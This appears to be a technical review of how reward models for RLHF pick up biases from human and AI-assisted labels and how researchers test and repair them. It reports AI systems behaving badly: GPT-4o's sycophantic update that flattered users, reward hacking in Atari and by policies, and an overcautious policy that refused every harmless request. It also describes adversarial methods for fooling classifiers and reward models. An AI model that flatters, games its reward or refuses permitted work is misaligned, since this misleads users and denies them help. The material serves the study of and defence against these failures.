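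People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right number after each rejection. Beck and colleagues treat this as a sign that extra work discourages corrections. Yet accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement (68% against 66%), because people also rejected fewer correct suggestions. This difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for who took part. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor starting with three correct or three incorrect suggestions made a clear difference.

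People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random. The experiment also does not show how well the same people would have done without suggestions, because everyone saw them.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include an unaided group. Its 410 annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations, including one set about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York. Many quotations could reasonably be read in more than one way. Five people labelled each quotation, either alone or with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama.

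Without help, most annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested for the New York quotations. When they saw its suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%. The share of suggested labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and was highest when the interface highlighted the labels in advance. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

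Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but worked no faster. They took 54 seconds per quotation alone and 66 to 91 seconds with help, partly because those with help also had to rate the suggestions.

Some of this shift may have been an improvement. An annotator with 20 possible labels to remember can overlook one that fits, and a suggestion is a useful reminder. But subjective labels have no answer key, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was improvement and how much was deference to the suggestions.

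The usual checks would have missed the shift. Annotators did about equally well on simple test questions with or without help, because those questions had clear answers, and agreement between annotators rose with help. GPT-4's suggestions could change the count for even a common theme. Most annotators found "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotations when working alone and in 19 with the suggestions.

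Labels made with a model's help also make that model look better. GPT-4 was graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model finds the right labels without adding wrong ones. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels had not changed.

The same problem affects one test of the Skywork protocol. Liu and colleagues had their objective gold pairs labelled again and compared the new labels with the originals. People without AI tools matched 81% of the original labels, while models guided by people and by similar gold examples matched 93%. The annotators who made the original labels could also use AI tools, which gave the AI-based method an advantage, so its higher match rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI help corrects human mistakes.

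To save time, the Skywork team sometimes had models judge whether each answer was correct before an annotator saw the pair. The annotator still read the answers, but the model's verdict could have influenced the gold label. The researchers did not test how often annotators accepted wrong verdicts.

### Keeping the human judgement separate

The form of help affects how people use it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several kinds of AI help for people judging factual accuracy. When people saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided raters on items where the model was wrong. Adding the model's confidence did not prevent this. Showing people only search results, or a debate for and against the claim, did not help when the model was right or hurt when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored this help.

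A verdict can therefore raise average accuracy and still do harm on rare cases. Suppose reviewers are right 75% of the time alone. With a model's verdict, they are right 90% of the time when the model is right and 55% when it is wrong. If the model is right on 90% of common questions, reviewers' accuracy on them rises to

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 86.5%

If it is right on only 40% of questions about an unusual kidney disease, their accuracy on those falls to

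0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 69%

The average across all questions would hardly register this loss, because the rare questions are so few.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer might always defer to the AI. It describes an alternative, which is to have people and models label the same items separately and then combine their labels. This keeps their errors more independent, so a disagreement is a better sign that something is wrong.

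Suppose a person and a model each choose the wrong answer in 20% of two-way comparisons, independently of each other. They agree on 68% of pairs, and only about 6% of those agreed labels are wrong. The project can send the other 32% to a reviewer. Now suppose the person sees the model's choice first, copies it half the time, and judges independently the other half. They then agree on 84% of pairs, and about 14% of the agreed labels are wrong.

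| | Separate labels | Model's choice shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Person's error rate | 20% | 20% |
| Pairs on which person and model agree | 68% | 84% |
| Wrong labels among those agreed pairs | 6% | 14% |

The person's accuracy does not change, but agreement is now much weaker evidence that a label is right. Fewer pairs go to a reviewer, and more mistakes go unreviewed.

Labelling separately from the model doesn't help if the annotator would have to guess. A compromise is to ask annotators for a first choice, show them the model's critique, let them revise, and keep both labels. The critique is useful if annotators usually change wrong labels to right ones, but if they do the reverse just as often, it is only moving them towards the model. Measuring this requires some pairs with correct labels established without that model's help.

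A project can also withhold suggestions on a random sample of pairs to find out whether they shift labels in one direction. Suppose annotators choose the longer answer 55% of the time without suggestions and 65% with them. The reward gap that fits their labels then rises from 0.20 to 0.62 in favour of the longer answer. With 1,000 pairs in the unaided sample, the margin of error on the 55% is about three percentage points, so a ten-point shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

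## Testing the trained reward model for learned biases

Developers usually test a new reward model on preference pairs held out from its training. But as the example of the strained annotators showed, a reward model that shares its annotators' bias scores higher on such a test than one that doesn't.

To find a bias the annotators shared, testers need a standard other than the annotators' judgments. They can use a benchmark with independently checked answers, or change one feature of an answer and see whether the score changes. They can also read the answers that the reward model scores highest.

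### Benchmarks that set style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) paired correct answers with subtly wrong ones for more than 1,300 prompts. GPT-4o wrote both answers in most pairs, so a reward model could not succeed by recognising a stronger model's writing. For factual questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert errors, and people checked both versions. For maths and code, the researchers generated many answers and used known solutions or software tests to pick a right one and a wrong one.

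They then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Every correct version is compared with every wrong version, giving nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the richer style in the three Easy comparisons, the styles match in the three Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the three Hard ones.

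In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake. The longer wrong answer scored only 0.18 above the correct one, but with a weak drift penalty (λ = 0.1), the ideal policy would multiply its odds against the correct answer by six.

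| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Of the nearly 40 models researchers tested in 2024, the Skywork model had the best average, yet it did worse than guessing on the Hard comparisons. On hard maths it was right only 28.4% of the time. Skywork's newer results show that later models do much better. SOLAR was more accurate on Hard than on Easy, which suggests the opposite bias, towards short, plain answers. Because this bias can also produce a good Hard score, testers should always read that score beside the Easy score.

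*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers four answers per prompt, usually with only one correct, so a random choice is right 25% of the time instead of 50%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unreleased questions from real chatbot users, so they are unlikely to have appeared in a reward model's training data. Models scored roughly 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

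Each of the benchmark's 102 Ties prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several equally good answers. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0, it has the order right, but the gap of 0.5 between "green" and "brown" is smaller than the 1.5 between "red" and "green". Training on these scores would do more to make the policy say "red" than to stop it from saying "brown".

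Neither benchmark provides much evidence about ambiguous cases. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided safety questions on which users might disagree. Their factual items have a different weakness. Two language models judged which answers were accurate, and the researchers kept only the answers on which both agreed. The researchers spot-checked the results, but a mistake that both models missed could still enter the answer key, and questions too hard for either model would tend to drop out.

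### How well benchmark scores predict the policy

A benchmark is useful to a developer if reward models that score well on it also train better policies. Liu, Yao and colleagues checked this with four reward models and the policies trained on them. Across maths, code and safety tasks, the correlation between RM-Bench accuracy and policy performance was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. With so few models, a correlation of 0.55 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, explaining that code answers tend to share a style. Even so, such choices make a good correlation easier to find.

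Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, but was less reliable at predicting the performance of policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A high-scoring reward model could produce a poor policy if the two came from different families of language model. One likely reason is that best-of-N only chooses among answers the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards answers that no benchmark has sampled.

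Among the best reward models, a higher benchmark score may even go with worse training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and the results of training with them. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For benchmarks of individual users' preferences, the best correlation was 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. On this evidence, a benchmark can help developers reject a weak reward model but is not enough on its own to choose among strong ones.

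### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair isolates one of the many influences that a benchmark score combines. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to test four public reward models for biases involving five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The paper counts an answer as vague if it touches on many points without being specific about any.

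The test used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions were generated to contain an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were research questions about language technology, for which a specific answer is clearly better.

Rewriting an answer to add a feature such as jargon can also change other things, for instance by fixing a clumsy sentence. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. For example, a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" might be compared with a plain one about exercise and healthy blood pressure. Any general polish from GPT-4o should appear in both.

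Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, and the majority set the human label. Paid online workers judged four of the features, and three of the researchers judged vagueness because it required specialist knowledge. The researchers then calculated two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree

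Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. Reward models were close to neutral about jargon on average, choosing the version with more of it in 47.5% of pairs, while people disliked jargon and chose that version in 20.9%. Both strongly favoured structured answers, which the reward models chose 89.5% of the time.

A reward model can favor a feature about as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual answers. People and reward models chose the sycophantic version at similar rates, but they disagreed on about 41% of the pairs. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features.

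That figure is not an error rate, because people often disagreed among themselves. The paper's agreement figures imply that only about one in six length pairs got a unanimous vote, even after the researchers left out ties. If 60% of people prefer the shorter version of every pair, a majority of three will favour the longer one 35% of the time. A reward model that always chose the shorter version would count as miscalibrated on those 35% of pairs. The difference in skew is better evidence of a bias, since chance disagreements partly cancel out over 100 pairs.

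Three AI models that researchers often use as judges had biases too. They chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. A developer who tests for sycophancy with an AI judge could therefore miss much of it.

### Tracing the bias to the training labels

All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of those pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, it was labelled as preferred 54.4% of the time.

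The jargon result helps explain why a reward model can learn a preference that people don't have. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in well-informed answers, so people may choose the better answer despite its jargon. In counterfactual pairs that held the rest of the answer roughly constant, people chose the version with jargon only a fifth of the time. A reward model trained on the ordinary data has no direct way to separate the effect of jargon on the label from the effect of answer quality.

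The correlations show a similar pattern. Across the counterfactual pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. These results fit the explanation that the models exaggerated small imbalances in their labels, but they do not prove it. A direct test would be to train one reward model on the original data and another on a balanced version, then compare them on the same pairs.

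### Repairing the model with new pairs

The researchers tried to correct the biases by training the reward models further on new pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. The chosen answer was unchanged and remained the preferred one. Since the rejected answer was already worse, adding a feature such as empty jargon should not change the correct label, so nobody had to judge the new pair. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

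This reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's from 20.5% to 10.0%. The paper's figures of 6.9% and 10.6% for these reductions are percentage points, with a small rounding difference in the second. In relative terms, miscalibration fell by about a sixth and the skew difference by about half. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

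| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly distinguishable from chance. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The reward models had favored structured answers about as much as people did, and sycophantic ones somewhat less. Training on the new pairs still led them to penalize both features, because the answer with the feature was always the rejected one.

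The test may also overstate how well the repair worked. GPT-4o created the training pairs and the test pairs with the same kind of rewriting instructions, so the reward models could have learned to recognise its particular way of adding jargon. The researchers did not train a policy on the repaired models, and they used only English questions with no earlier conversation.

### Editing the reward model directly

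*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward model instead of its training data. In most reward models, a large network turns an answer into a list of numbers, and a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. BiasReducer changes only those final weights. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

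The method first learns how each feature appears in the network's numbers, using measurements such as word counts and, for most features, deliberate rewrites. It then finds the direction C in which the numbers move as the feature increases. If w is the list of weights and s is the strength of the edit,

new weights = w − s × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

Suppose the network produces only two numbers, one for length and one for correctness, with weights of 3 and 2. If longer answers also tend to be more correct, C might be (1, 0.5). Then w · C is 4 and C · C is 1.25, so an edit with s = 1 subtracts 3.2 from the first weight and 1.6 from the second. The new weights are −0.2 and 0.4. The model no longer rewards length, but correctness also has only a fifth of its former weight. To limit this damage, the researchers chose edit strengths that lowered accuracy on held-out preference pairs by at most 2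 percentage points.

For each new dataset, BiasReducer selects up to four edits. It ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. The researchers applied it to five reward models and compared it with further training on extra preference pairs. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test set | Original model | Further training | BiasReducer |
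|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The gains average 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, but every test set consists of pairs in which the answer in the style that reward models tend to favor is labeled worse. In Arena-StyleConflict, human voters always preferred the shorter answer, so always picking the shorter answer would score 100%. The results show that the edits weaken the reward models' preference for those styles, but not how often the edited models reject a long answer that is better, which RM-Bench's Easy comparisons would measure.

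BiasReducer also selects its edits without using data on which answers people prefer. This saves labelling, but the method would treat a legitimate preference as a bias. For example, a score can depend on length because readers of that dataset need detailed answers. A person still has to decide whether such a preference is legitimate.

Training a policy is a better way to check for side effects. The researchers trained two small policies with one of the reward models, before and after editing it, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge answers to 100 new prompts.

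| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

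The edits removed much of the padding without lowering the judged quality. The difference in sycophancy was only four answers for one policy and eight for the other, and the judge was a single AI model. The test also used the reward model that had gained most from editing on Arena-StyleConflict, so other reward models might improve their policies less.

### Reading the highest-scored answers

Counterfactual pairs and edits can test only for features that testers have already thought of. To find an unexpected bias, testers can generate many answers to each prompt and read the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose a policy has an odd habit in 1% of its answers, and the reward model scores the habit so highly that any answer with it ranks first. If testers generate 64 answers per prompt, the habit will appear in about 47% of the top answers. A tester who reads the top answers to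 20 prompts will almost certainly notice it, whereas 20 randomly chosen answers have only an 18% chance of including it.

The tester should also read some low-scored answers, since a good refusal or a short correct reply near the bottom can reveal a bias. This reading is slow and depends on the tester's judgement, so its findings are often impressions rather than measurements. An episode at OpenAI shows how developers can give such impressions less weight than measurements.

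### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

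OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of what caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

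This can happen even when the primary signal has no fault. Suppose it scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. If each has half the weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. Testing the primary reward model alone would not reveal the problem, so developers also need to test the combined reward. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

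Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares a new version with the old one, and the small number of users who received the update seemed to like it. Such tests rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged and were not an independent check on it.

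Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because it had good results and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, and planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try certain updates early. These explanations are the company's own, and it called its view of the causes an early assessment.

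### A reward for creature words

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a less serious case, in which the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff found this while investigating verbal tics, because a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included.

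The cause became clearer with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore used the word at nearly 80 times the rate of other responses. Staff compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined.

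This comparison resembles a counterfactual test, although the answers could also differ in other ways. OpenAI does not explain how it built the reward, so the case does not show that human labels contained the preference.

The habit also spread beyond the personality that developers had rewarded for it. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI suspects that later training reused some of the model's own answers and so reinforced the habit. A test limited to the Nerdy personality would have missed much of this effect.

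OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. GPT-5.5 started training before staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to Codex, the company's coding tool, not to mention the creatures.

### Authority to act on a finding

The GPT-4o testers noticed a problem before the release but could not stop the launch. Better detection would have helped, since an impression that the model was "slightly off" is weak evidence against a successful A/B test. OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Even a precise sycophancy score might not have changed the decision if it had been one bad result among many good ones.

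Giving every tester a veto can block sound updates as well as faulty ones. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates, 2 of them seriously faulty, and testers object to both of these and to 4 of the sound ones. With vetoes, the company holds back 4 sound updates to stop 2 faulty ones. If good user ratings can override any objection, both faulty updates may go out, particularly when users enjoy the fault.

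A middle course is to let an objection pause the release until someone tests the specific concern. For GPT-4o, staff could have given the old and new versions the same prompts from users with false beliefs or rash plans, and compared how often each version agreed. The company would need to decide beforehand how large an increase in agreement blocks the release, and who may make an exception. Otherwise the people who want to launch can decide afterwards that the increase is acceptable.

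A reviewer who finds that a reward model rewards flattery needs the authority to keep it out of policy training until someone has corrected the labels, repaired the model or reduced its weight in the combined reward. Removing a faulty reward may not be enough once a policy has learned a habit from it, as OpenAI found when words for creatures turned up in the training data for its next model.

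## Whether human review reduces failures on rare cases

When a reviewer corrects the labels on a rare case, the reward model may score similar cases more accurately. But the corrections may be too few to change its scores, or they may cause mistakes on other requests. To find out which happens, researchers have to train models with and without the corrections and compare how they behave.

### What a convincing test needs

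Researchers should choose the rare test cases before they train any model. For drug doses in kidney disease, for example, specialists would write the test prompts and decide what counts as a failure before training starts. If testers pick the cases afterwards, they can easily end up with ones on which the reviewed model happens to do well.

A fair comparison also needs the same amount of data with and without review. Review often adds labels, and extra labels can help whether or not a reviewer chose them. A fair test might train two reward models on 100,000 pairs each. One training set would include 2,000 pairs that reviewers corrected or added to cover rare cases, and the other would include 2,000 ordinary pairs instead.

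The researchers then have to train a policy on each reward model and count the policy's failures. A reward model can rank a prepared set of answers correctly and still give a high score to a bad answer that only a trained policy would write. They should also count failures on similar ordinary requests, because a policy could avoid giving wrong doses by refusing every question about medicines.

Testing whether human review reduces rare failures requires many prompts. If review halved a failure rate of 10%, each policy being compared would have to answer about 430 prompts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it halved a failure rate of 1%, each would have to answer about 4,700.

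None of the main studies meets all these conditions, so there is no direct evidence that human review of preference labels makes policies fail less on rare cases. A company may have run such a test without publishing it. Skywork's comparisons and other studies meet some of the conditions. Skywork's, for example, isolated the value of human guidance but measured average benchmark scores.

### Continued feedback in Atari games

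Christiano and colleagues compared game-playing agents that received feedback throughout training with agents whose reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start. The two groups had similar numbers of labels, about 5,000 to 5,500. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents without later feedback learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. They played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

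The researchers explain that an agent meets different situations as it improves. An untrained Pong agent misses most balls, so early comparisons mainly teach the reward model that missing is bad. Once the agent returns every ball, the reward model has learned little from them about whether an endless volley is worse than winning the point. Someone who compares clips of the improved agent can supply that preference.

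A case can be rare in the training data but very common in what the trained policy does. To keep up with the agent's changing behavior, the researchers' standard method for Atari gathered 500 comparisons before training and the rest during it. The reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels had enough influence.

This experiment used nearly equal amounts of data on both sides of the comparison and measured the policy by its true game score. But a computer program labeled the clips by checking which one earned more points, so there were no human mistakes for a reviewer to correct. The researchers also noticed the endless volleys during the experiment rather than choosing in advance to test for that failure.

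In separate runs, human labels worked about as well as the program's labels on most games, or slightly worse. Continued feedback from human annotators therefore probably helps too, though the benefit comes from labelling new behaviour rather than re-checking old labels. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) describe further cases of reward hacking in a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

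### Redwood's search for failures

Researchers can also pay people to look for failures and then train on the failures they find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. Their system added a sentence to a short story excerpt, and it failed if the new sentence introduced an injury to a character. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one introduced an injury so that the system could discard those likely to do so.

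This classifier was not a reward model. It learned from yes-or-no labels on single passages rather than from comparisons. The researchers also never trained the language model to get good scores from it, which is the step in RLHF that tends to expose a reward model's errors.

Contractors looked for passages that described an injury but that the classifier rated less than 5% likely to do so. They wrote the first batch by hand, and GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages to produce more. For the last batch, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements.

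After adding each batch, the team removed an equal number of ordinary passages and trained a new classifier, so all four classifiers learned from 166,210 examples. By the end, the three batches made up about 11% of the data.

| Measure | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
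| Injuries missed among 2,447 in ordinary text | 2 | 2 |

Retraining made failures about twice as hard to find, but it did not measurably change how often the classifier failed on ordinary text. The test could hardly have detected an improvement in that rate. Only 2,447 of the 100,033 random passages were injurious, and halving the true failure rate would on average have reduced two misses to one. The team would have needed about a million passages to expect even 20 misses from the first classifier. All four classifiers missed very few injurious passages because the team set them to be extremely cautious, which also made them reject about a quarter of harmless sentences.

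The contractors' examples were also often ambiguous. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the passages written to fool the classifier, compared with 0.39% of ordinary ones. In one typical example, a character's remark only hints that her companion cut somebody's throat the day before. Because of a misunderstanding with the vendor, labellers of the final test passages could not answer "Unsure", so many borderline passages counted as injuries. The search may therefore have taken longer partly because it was hard to find text that was only just injurious.

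Clear failures also remained. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), a later assessment, describes a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The final classifier gave this sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious. A researcher needed about 40 minutes to write the sentence with the tool.

Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising the style of its contractors' examples. The team had told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as they could while making sure the passage still described an injury, which drew them towards borderline text. It also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last batch, so contractors could keep using tricks that had already worked. The team concluded that it should have rewarded contractors for finding the most serious failures and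 retrained the classifier after many small batches.

The Redwood study does better than most at keeping the amount of training data equal, and it tested the classifiers on text that contractors had not written. But people labeled both the old and the new examples. The study therefore compares two ways of choosing which examples people label, and doesn't show what happens when nobody reviews the data.

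### Explicit rules and human labels at OpenAI

Safety requests are a small part of most preference datasets, and annotators need precise instructions to judge them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a study at OpenAI, reports that when annotators ranked answers to requests about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

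The researchers found a larger problem only after they had trained a policy, which was perfectly safe on their tests but refused every harmless request. Annotators had rated four answers to each prompt, and the instructions called for a diverse set but did not specify how often it should include a needless refusal. Only a third of the data on harmless requests contained a refusal with a low rating. As a result, the data had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones.

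Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on whether a request is harmful, and refusals win 75% of comparisons. The reward gap that fits those labels is log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 in favour of refusing. Each label could be correct, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing to fix. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it was enough to make the policy refuse everything.

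The researchers corrected the mix by replacing a flawed answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again. They compared the corrected human-data policy with one trained on explicit rules.

The rules break an ideal answer into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "judges the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to an ordinary reward model's score:

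total reward = r(answer) + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability of one statement, and each w is its weight. Suppose a user asks for help classifying a hateful sentence, and the policy should help. The reward model gives 1.0 to a refusal and 0.8 to a helpful answer. If the rules add 1 for complying and subtract 1 for refusing, and the grader is 90% sure in each case, the totals are 0.1 for the refusal and 1.7 for the helpful answer.

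People still chose the rules, and researchers labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions. The weights were set using synthetic answers. In the human-data version, experienced annotators followed detailed guidelines to rate answers to the safety prompts from 1 to 7.

Researchers on the team judged the finished policies without knowing which model wrote each answer. The first policy in the table was trained on helpfulness preference data that contained no unsafe requests.

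| Reward used to train the policy | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Helpfulness data and explicit rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

With the human labels, the policy gave no unsafe answers on this test but refused about one harmless request in seven. The rules scored better on the researchers' combined measure, which weights safety and answering harmless requests equally. Whether equal weighting is right depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal.

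On a test set of unsafe requests from real chatbot users, the policy trained on human labels gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the policy trained on rules. On a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the policy trained on human labels refused 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the one trained on rules. At these rates, 1,000 requests of each kind would produce about 47 failures with human labels (2 unsafe answers and 45 needless refusals) and about 45 with rules (40 unsafe answers and 5 needless refusals).

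An AI grader using the same kind of rules produced these last figures, so they may favour the policy trained on rules. Llama Guard, a separate safety model, also flagged fewer answers from the policy trained on human labels as unsafe, but the gap was smaller (1.2% against 4.8%).

Human labels and rules can also be used together. When the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, a smaller policy's needless refusals fell by about 16 percentage points, but its unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 3.8%.

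This study measured the policy's behaviour and sorted its prompts into categories in advance. However, it compared labels with rules, not reviewed labels with unreviewed ones, and the two approaches used very different amounts of human data. When the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 answers to even out the amounts, the policy did slightly worse overall, but different annotators had supplied the two sets.

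The human evaluation also contained no requests that called for the gentle, empathetic refusal OpenAI wanted for self-harm, so it doesn't show whether the rules solved the hotline problem. In automated tests, the policy at first handled the style of these refusals poorly. Increasing the share of such prompts in policy training improved the style without harming the other safety measures, which suggests that a policy needs enough training on a rare kind of request even when its rewards are sound.

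### Finding failures automatically

More recent work mostly uses models to search for a reward model's failures. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second scores poorly. When an answer scores above the target's usual level for that prompt, the attacker earns

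r(target) − k × r(second)

where k is usually greater than 1. With k = 2, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 5.5. An answer that scores 1.5 on both earns −1.5, so the attacker learns to look for disagreement.

The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers added about 1,000 training pairs that ranked an ordinary answer above one of these, then retrained the reward model and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked. They report that policy training could then run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

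Nobody had to label the new pairs, because the method assumes that the attacker's answer is worse. That is a safe assumption for random text, but it would be wrong for a good, unusual answer that the second model scores too low. The attacker also can't find a mistake that both models make, which is a limit of any comparison between reward models.

Part of the evidence comes from a simulation in which another reward model, standing in for human preferences, labeled the training data and judged the attacks. In the tests on public reward models, the judges included people and two AI models. The new pairs were added to the original data, so the two sides of the comparison did not have exactly equal amounts of data.

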